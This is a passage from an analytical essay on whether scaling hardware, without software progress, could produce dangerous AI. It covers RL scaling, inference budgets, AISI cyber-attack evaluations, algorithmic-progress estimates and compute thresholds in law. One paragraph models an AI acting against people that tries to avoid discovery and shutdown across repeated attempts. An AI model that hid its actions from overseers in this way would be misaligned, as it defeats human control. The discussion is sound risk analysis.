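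The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander expects faster progress than this, because the field has many more researchers than before and AI can increasingly help them. He also thinks that if scaling stopped working, laboratories would try the ideas they already had, using all the computers they had built.

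The rule is crude, and its answer depends on which past discoveries count as breakthroughs. But Alexander is arguing about when dangerous AI might arrive in the real world, and for that he needs only a modest chance of an early breakthrough. Under a software freeze, though, nobody could switch to a new paradigm, so AI could not gain any ability that transformers lack at every size.

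## What can longer reinforcement learning and longer running add?

The training recipe of December 2026 already includes reinforcement learning (RL) and long reasoning, so a laboratory could put more hardware into both without breaking the software freeze. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raises test scores by roughly the same amount, until the scores level off. Running a finished model for longer has so far produced similar gains with less compute, but it works well only when there is a way to check whether an answer is right.

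### Measuring the returns to RL

Most RL for reasoning uses tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 16, and the program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training code subtracts the average mark from each answer's mark and uses the difference to adjust the weights. If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers count for +0.75 and become more probable, while the wrong ones count for −0.25 and become less probable. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

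Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on measuring what extra RL buys. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

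R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the best recipe. With that value, a run of ten times C_mid achieves 99% of the possible gain, so more hardware could add only the last 1%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

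Different methods had different ceilings. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a better formula for turning marks into weight changes also raised it considerably. Other choices, such as how to rescale the marks, mostly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling. The distinction between these two kinds of choice is not sharp, because the ceiling hardly moved when Khatri and colleagues undid the choices in their finished recipe one at a time.

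A software freeze would lock in all of those choices. But larger batches, longer answers (up from 14,000 tokens to 32,000) and a larger model also raised the ceiling, and these mainly take more hardware. A model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. An RL ceiling is therefore specific to a model and a set of problems, and a laboratory with more chips could raise it by starting from a bigger base model.

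Two large companies have since reported steady gains over long training runs. Microsoft AI reports that scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of training over thousands of steps, starting from a model that had never been trained on written-out chains of reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern, along with smooth gains on tasks left out of training. Scores could still hit a ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training.

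In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the results, and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code bent towards a ceiling. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were much less reliable than those for mathematics. Because the runs followed different curves even when compute only about doubled, a forecast for a thousandfold increase deserves little trust.

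### What RL costs compared with longer reasoning

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates how much more RL it would take to match the gains from longer reasoning. It uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, one as the model gets more RL and the other as it gets more tokens to think with. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that both covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, longer reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would take 10,000 times more RL.

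Ord checked the rule against OpenAI's next model, o3. Across o1 and o3 together, RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude and the score rose from about 26% to 88%, close to what the rule predicts. The rule also implies that ten times more RL raises the score about as much as three times more reasoning, which roughly fits the gap between o1 and o3.

Companies could still scale up RL at first without adding much to total training compute, because they started with so little of it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only about 9% to the total. By July 2025, xAI's presentation of Grok 4 suggested that the company was using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten.

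A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would be about 400 times larger than Grok 4's. If half of Grok 4's compute was RL and all of the increase went into more RL, RL would grow about 800-fold. By Ord's rule, that would help as much as letting the model reason 28 times as long, enough to raise a test score from 20% to a little over 60%. This gain would be useful but well short of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Ord estimates would take a millionfold increase in RL. He concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over, and that most of the remaining gains would come from giving models more time to reason.

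Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but calls the data thin. Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and better methods can change the slope a great deal. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast as a standard older method on comparable tests, though at much lower compute. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost. A freeze would rule out further improvements of this kind but keep those made between o1 and December 2026, so Ord's rule probably underestimates today's recipe.

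### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

If RL only teaches a model to use what pretraining has already given it, no amount of RL will take the model beyond what its base model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. The RL-trained models did better than their base models with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries.

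The base model might have guessed some answers, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems in one collection. For 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model find good solutions more often but had not given it new ones, and that the model had lost some solutions during training.

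Cheng and colleagues describe two replies. One team found that much longer RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. Another found that the comparison can change if the reasoning has to be right as well as the answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reaches the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues, for training that presents tasks in a chosen order. Meta's graph shows pass@16 rising with pass@1, but 16 tries are too few to settle the question, since the base models in the 2025 study often needed more than that to catch up.

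Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised the score on one try and lowered it on 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% on 1,024 tries. They also sorted solutions by strategy. In 16 answers to the same question, the base model used 3.24 strategies on average and the RL-trained model used 2.66. Yet about 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16, though some of those strategies would probably have appeared in a larger sample from the base model.

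They attribute this to RL changing how often a model picks each strategy. When RL makes a very rare strategy common, the model solves problems it could not have solved before in any reasonable number of tries, even though the strategy is not strictly new. This matters nearly as much for danger as a new ability would, because a plan with many steps becomes workable only once the model gets each step right most of the time.

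However, RL can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. If the model solves a problem once in a million tries, a batch of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from it. With more hardware, a laboratory could make a million attempts, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success, or pretrain a larger base model that succeeds more often. A million attempts at a long task would take a great deal of compute, and the benefit of a larger model depends on what a lower pretraining loss would do, which is uncertain.

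### The supply of tasks

RL also uses up its tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained on the same problems repeatedly and permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. This raised the final score, since the model learns almost nothing from easy problems. But a stronger model masters its problems sooner, so a much larger run needs more and harder problems.

Laboratories now buy these tasks. Mercor, Surge and Handshake sell human-written data and training environments, and SemiAnalysis' *The future of meta superintelligence* puts their annual revenue at $1 billion or more each. Several firms barely a year old had around $100 million. SemiAnalysis infers that the market will supply good data if demand is strong enough. That may be right for the next few years, but what laboratories will pay now is weak evidence that a hundred times more tasks would be as useful.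 Under a freeze, laboratories could presumably buy more tasks of the kinds they already use, much as they could collect more text, but a new kind of task with a new way of marking it would count as software progress.

Long tasks are a bigger problem than a shortage of tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that work that takes a person a week takes an AI agent billions of tokens. Suppose it takes one billion and the model makes 16 attempts at each task. Two thousand such tasks would then use 32 trillion tokens, slightly more than Microsoft AI used in the main part of its pretraining. The model would get only 32,000 yes-or-no marks from them, one per attempt, whereas in pretraining it would have learned from every token. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does, and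 the disadvantage grows with the length of the task.

### Running the same model for longer

On the strictest freeze, the weights stay as they are and the hardware can only run them more. The simplest way to use it is to try again. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance on one try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
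|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator can also let the model work longer on one attempt, so that it can test its ideas and recover from mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, measured how much this helps. It ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tests and allowed them far more tokens than evaluators usually do. When a model's working text grew too long, the testing software replaced the early part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved.

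| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
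| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the tests' usual token budgets are already large. HealthBench is different, because all six models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens, and more than 600 times that budget improved their scores very little. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a more elaborate program around the same model might make better use of the extra tokens.

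Newer models generally did better with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. The benefit of longer running therefore depends on when the software is frozen. A hundred times more running time would have helped a model frozen in 2023 very little, but a model frozen in December 2026 could probably benefit from much of it.

Money limits running a model for longer less than it limits training, but a software freeze would remove most of the usual fall in costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling five- to tenfold a year, largely because smaller models catch up with larger ones and models learn to reason more briefly. With fixed weights, only better chips would lower the cost. If their performance per dollar grew about 30% a year, a tenfold reduction would take almost nine years.

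### Cyber tasks at different budgets

AISI's computer security tests show most clearly how a dangerous ability grows with the running budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular on models from November 2025 or earlier. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in its earlier estimates. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

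McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models on 71 of these tasks, with five attempts at each. None had levelled off at 50 million tokens. They also analysed a much longer exercise, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the end. The other two had levelled off, the oldest at a low level and the newest, Mythos Preview, after completing most of the steps. AISI reports that no model finished the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens.

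AISI also expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models of spring 2026, the horizon on the shorter cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Giving the same models twenty times as much computation made the horizon about seven times longer.

If that rate continued, a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would take roughly 100 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's most expensive 50-million-token runs in March cost just under $60, so at the same price per token, each attempt would cost about $120,000. A company or a government could easily pay that. But the trend may not hold that far, since the estimate extrapolates to 2,000 times the largest token budget it is based on. AISI also warns that the tests cover only one field and that gains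 from more tokens may not carry over to every kind of software work.

### Why checking decides how much hardware helps

Computer security suits this approach because success is usually obvious. A model trying to reach a protected file can check whether it has the file, and if it doesn't, it can normally try something else. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work in this way, and may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

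Comparing runs with and without feedback supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Even 9 points is a high estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Most failed runs also ended for reasons other than running out of tokens. On three of the five tests, at least 92% of them ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, which a larger token budget would not have changed.

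Splitting the budget between several attempts also helps only if the operator can pick out the right answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of ten separate attempts was right 61% of the time, compared with 42% for one long attempt using the same total number of tokens.

Even a fairly good checker may not be enough to identify a sound design. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 contains a sound design, and a checker accepts every sound design but also one bad design in 1,000. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about one good design and ten bad ones. Out of a million, it will accept about 100 good designs and 1,000 bad ones, so the operator still has only about a 9% chance of picking a good one. To do better, somebody has to build and test the designs, and faster chips do not speed up laboratories or factories.

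Some actions reveal whether they worked but can't be repeated safely. An AI acting against people would have to avoid discovery, and a failed attempt might expose it. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the AI caught and shut down, its overall chance of success would be at most one in six, however many attempts its computing power allowed.

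## How fast has software cut the compute that a given ability needs?

Better software has probably cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three to ten each year. Estimates range from less than two to about sixty, partly because they measure different things. The rate determines how much of recent progress a software freeze would have prevented. We can also use it to convert Cotra's and Kokotajlo's compute requirements, which assumed the methods of 2020, to the methods of December 2026.

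For a while, the standard estimate was that software cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, or by half about every eight months. Anson Ho and colleagues published it in 2024, using data on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, and its data end just before reasoning models arrived. Its range was also very wide, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold once they had updated the data. Most newer estimates are higher.

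### Following the cheapest model

In the simpler of the two main methods, a researcher picks a test score, finds the first model that reached it, and then looks for later models that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher plots the compute these models used over time, and the slope of a line fitted to the points gives the yearly gain.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. Across twelve score levels, the median drop in the compute needed to reach a given score was 16-fold per year. An average weighted by how much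 Scher trusted each level was 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

The estimated gain per year varied enormously between score levels. At a score of 20, it was 8.6-fold, based on eight record-holders over more than two years. At 45, it was 30,000-fold, based on six models released within seven months, and at 50 it was twofold, based on two models released five weeks apart. Scher gave the estimate at 50 no weight, but gave the one at 45 about 12% of the total weight. Without it, the weighted average would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold per year.

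A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model would look like a huge improvement. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average came out at 44-fold a year, and the median was still 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the objection but still trusted the median more.

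Developers also increasingly tune models to do well on known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. The commenter thought the method overestimates progress for these reasons, but agreed that threefold was too low. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

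This rate measures how quickly others can catch up with an ability that some model already has. Catching up can be unusually fast, because developers can train on the stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. The rate is the right one for estimating how soon a small group could build what only a giant company can build today. For the freeze, we instead need to know how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody has done that training run, so researchers have to estimate the amount.

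### Separating compute from software with a formula

The other method fits a formula that relates ability, compute and time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the formula is

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, the researchers used three families of models from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The four models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in their scores should come from compute alone. That makes the families a small natural experiment in frozen software. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds 0.39 points of ability on the study's scale.

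With k known, they could calculate b for every other model with a compute estimate. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

yearly gain = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimated gain a lot. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and about twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

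The study found that the best models improved by 0.55 points a year. If software contributed 0.30 of those points, freezing software would have roughly halved the rate of progress, provided that training compute kept growing about 4.5-fold a year. But estimates of software's contribution range from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so a freeze might have removed anywhere from a fifth of the progress to nearly all of it.

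GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. To close that gap with hardware alone, GPT-4's software would have needed about 500 times as much compute (e^(1.05/0.168)). The highest value of k gives about 190 times, and the lowest gives about 6,300. These estimates assume that the line stays straight and that a much bigger GPT-4 could make up for not being trained to reason at length.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also builds a statistical model, in which spending on compute contributes to software progress. Epoch AI lists the paper's estimate as a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 40. Whitfill has also pointed out that other estimates of this kind assume every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. This assumption is clearly false, and it could make software progress look much faster or slower than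 it was.

### Putting the estimates together

In its newsletter in 2026, Epoch AI found problems with all of these estimates. Developers often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each trend line is based on only a handful of models. In an extreme example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be more than 200-million-fold.

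The review's author, who had worked on some of the earlier estimates, still thought several-fold progress each year was likely, because different methods point to it. Some more direct evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. Comparing its score with how quickly older GPT models' scores rose with compute suggests that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. But OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, in which case the comparison leaves out much of the compute used to create it.

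The author's best guess was a tenfold reduction in compute a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is higher than most of the pretraining estimates because it includes post-training, where evidence is scarcest. Early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, but too few companies publish their post-training compute to establish a trend.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central yearly gain | Range |
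|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200, around a final guess of 20 |

A company can measure its own progress more directly, because it has the scaling curve for last year's methods. It can use that curve to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed to match its new model, then divide by the compute it actually used. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from this calculation. The result is almost exactly the figure we need to estimate the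 effect of freezing software, but it relies on extending the old curve to larger runs than anyone tried with the old methods.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that he considers pretraining loss a much better guide to a model's ability than total training compute. He also expected that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not slow its own research.

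Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than that amount, many of them much less, whereas Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. If some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, software must account for at least a fivefold difference. But the yearly gain within a single company could be smaller, because this comparison is between two companies as well as two years. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and xAI may have used its compute poorly.

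In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26, but now thinks some of them took less than 10^26. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind recent models, whether from Anthropic or other developers, they underestimate how much the software has improved.

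A company may need a lot of hardware even if a single training run uses little compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. The compute counted for a finished model also normally excludes the training of any larger model that produced its data.

### Rules that count operations

Software progress is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and several of the most capable models of 2026 may fall below it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the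 rules.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. McCandlish expects it to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it could raise costs for smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests that the gap is much smaller for many of these models.

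A lower threshold also goes out of date. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^25 in about two years if software cuts the compute needed threefold a year, in 15 months at sixfold, and in one year at tenfold. McCandlish therefore wants rules to also depend on what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

International agreements have a similar weakness. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public. It assumes that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use those advances dangerously. If 10^26 FLOP is already enough for a frontier model, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that the improvements of 2026 cut the compute needed about threefold. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP,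 which is also a guess, a developer with all of those improvements would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

A fixed compute threshold would keep corresponding to the same level of ability only if software stopped improving. A regulator would then need to determine the dangerous amount of compute only once.

### What the software consisted of

Much of this progress came from better data. In their small training runs, Patel and Han found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from everything else in the recipe. The model recipes ranged from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest text collection had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that enough Reddit users had upvoted. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick pages that improve a model.

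Patel and Han compared the models by benchmark scores because the training text changed from run to run, which would have made comparing losses on one fixed text misleading. Benchmark scores are noisier, so they ran some experiments several times. They describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large as the gain from model changes. But the two factors multiply, so it is more natural to compare their logarithms, and by that measure data provided about two thirds of the progress.

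Together, the two factors give a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A rate of tenfold a year would have given a millionfold gain over the same period. Some of this difference arises because Patel and Han used only public methods, did no post-training and didn't study synthetic data. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones.

Patel and Han expect data selection to matter less for large models because these can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm, and because strict filtering can leave so little text that they have to train on it dozens of times.

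Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He counts the transformer, with well-chosen settings, as one big advance. He thinks other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He attributes the largest of these gains, two- or threefold, to the mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. He estimates that five other well-known changes together gave less than a 1.5-fold gain, and he allows another twofold gain for tricks that earlier studies missed.

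That is far below the fourfold a year that Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025, which would come to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted better data, or programming that merely kept larger clusters running efficiently. But Byrnes also says that he has no experience training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal. Amodei may also have meant that the rate had only recently risen to about fourfold, in which case the seven-year total would be smaller.

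Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be made up as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

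Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, close to the 44 that Patel and Han later measured. This only weakly supports both figures, because Byrnes chose his factors to give the right total. Both comparisons also start from GPT-2 and involve small amounts of compute.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, argues that large gains exist without distillation or synthetic data. Gopher, a model from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The published description of Gopher's algorithms doesn't obviously explain this. Better selection of ordinary text might, which would fit Byrnes's view that data matters most. The older model had the better software in this case, so release dates can be a misleading guide to software quality.

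Epoch AI agrees that data probably provided much of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, and it is hard to see how architecture alone could make the newer model a million times more efficient. Training on a stronger model's outputs can save far more compute than changing the architecture. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took 3% of the larger model's training compute.

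Much of this work on data depends more on expensive labour than on invention. Freezing the recipe excludes any of the work that changes how the data are prepared, but someone asking only whether dangerous AI needs a new scientific idea might reasonably allow it.

### What today's training runs are worth in 2020 terms

To compare today's models with the older requirements, we can convert their training compute into effective compute, with 2020 as the reference year. If software improved g-fold each year, then

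effective compute in 2020 terms = training compute × g^6

The table does this for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The last column converts in the other direction, from 10^35 FLOP, roughly Cotra's median requirement with 2020 methods, to the amount needed with 2026 methods.

| Yearly gain | Gain over six years | 10^26 FLOP today, in 2020 terms | 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms, with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
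| 1.9 (small pretraining runs) | 44 | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 3 | 729 | 7 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^32 |
| 6 | about 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 10 | 1 million | 10^32 | 10^29 |

If software has cut the compute a given ability needs by threefold a year, today's training run, adjusted for that progress, exceeds the 10^28 FLOP median of Cotra's lifetime anchor but is far below the 10^31 median of her short-horizon anchor. At sixfold a year, the adjusted figure is half the short-horizon median, and at tenfold it is ten times that median. It doesn't reach 10^35 FLOP at any of these rates. Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase started from about 10^23 FLOP, and hardware has since provided three of its twelve orders of magnitude. Software would have added about three more at threefold a year, nearly five at sixfold and six at tenfold.

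The last column matters more for the freeze. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030. If software has improved tenfold a year, that is twice what Cotra's median would require with today's methods, so hardware alone could close the remaining gap within a few years. At sixfold a year, the run would be ten times too small, and at threefold about 700 times too small. Barnett's later estimate of 10^32 FLOP used 2023 methods, so it needs adjusting for only three years of software progress. It falls to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP at threefold a year, 5 × 10^29 at sixfold and 10^29 at tenfold. Even the largest of these is only about 20 times the run that Epoch AI thought feasible.

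How fast software improved in the past therefore makes a large difference to whether hardware scaling alone could produce an extinction-level AI, and it also changes which shortage matters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the usable stock of human text supports only about 3 × 10^28 FLOP of training, less than any figure in the last column.

The more optimistic rows may be too optimistic. Cotra's requirement allowed researchers a few years to work with 2020 methods, so it already includes some of the later improvement, and subtracting all of that improvement counts some of it twice. The tenfold rate also includes post-training gains on benchmarks, many of which have answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning may have cut the compute needed for competition mathematics a hundredfold while doing much less for judgement in a long project, but Cotra's requirement was for an AI that could transform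 the whole economy.

The tenfold row implies that today's models have had the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP of 2020-style training, yet they have not made the world economy grow ten times faster. This suggests that either the tenfold rate is too high or the lower compute requirements were too low, though it does not contradict Cotra's estimates, since she put 25% of her probability on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. The conversion to 2020-style training assumes that software gains are equally large for small and large training runs.

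## Would those software gains exist without larger computers?

Many of the software gains would have been much smaller without larger computers. Some improvements, called scale-dependent innovations, save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. Much of the gain that analysts credit to such an improvement came from running an existing idea on more hardware, so a software freeze would not have prevented it.

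### The transformer's growing advantage

The transformer is the clearest case. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size from each token to the next. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at several sizes on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design. To reach a loss that takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a considerably lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.)

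The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with the old design and as C^(−q) with the new one. If p and q are equal, the new design saves the same factor at every size. If q is larger, then

compute-efficiency gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new design. With invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.25, so it rises tenfold whenever compute rises 10,000-fold.

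The second big scale-dependent change was the switch from the 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from the scaling laws without running new experiments. The two sets of advice work about equally well for small training runs, but as runs get larger, a developer who follows the 2020 advice wastes more and more compute on a model that is too big for its training text. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice until Chinchilla's appeared, which is unclear for many models.

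Most of the other changes tested saved less than a factor of two each. These included better optimisers, new ways to encode each token's position, and new ways to keep the numbers inside the network in a sensible range. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure at that scale was 7.9. An early transformer and a modern one improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

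Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the computers of later years. The two versions of the paper give different totals but similar shares.

| Version of the paper | Estimate for | Gain over an LSTM | Share from the two scale-dependent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | 6,930-fold | 89% |
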